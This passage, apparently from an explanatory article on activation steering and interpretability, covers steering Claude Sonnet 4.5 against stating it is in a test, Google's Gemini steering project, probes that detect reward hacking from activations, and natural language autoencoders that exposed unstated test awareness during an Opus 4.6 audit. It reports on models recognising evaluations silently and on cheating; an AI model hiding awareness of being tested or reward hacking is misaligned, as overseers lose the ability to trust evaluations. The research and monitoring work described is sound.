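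The same may happen in an audit. When Sonnet 4.5 stops writing that it is in a test, it may have stopped treating the situation as a test, or it may only have stopped writing so. Anthropic suggests that some of its directions may relate to stating that the situation is a test and others to recognising it, which would explain why all of them reduced the statements but only some changed the behaviour. For an operator, the absence of a phrase is therefore weak evidence that steering has removed the behaviour behind it.

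### What developers use in practice

Most published uses of steering by large developers are for research and auditing. In 2024, as a demonstration, Anthropic let the public chat for a day with a version of Claude in which it had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic researchers also helped develop activation capping, but the published results cover only open models. Anthropic does use inoculation for production models, but only during training.

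The Gemini project came closer to a product. For its own purposes, a team inside Google at first strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt. After Gemini 1.5 was updated to its second version, the team strongly preferred the system prompt. The researchers had also found that their vectors lowered MMLU scores when the model reasoned step by step, and concluded that production use would require a gate. They ended the project but remained interested in gated steering, especially for correcting specific faults.

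Developers have found more immediate uses for reading activations than for changing them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating from a model's activations in real time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5, among other cases, had influenced him.

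Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less about how it reaches an answer. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

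One response is to translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy, $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $R(V(h))$. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

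The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, including changing the prompt.
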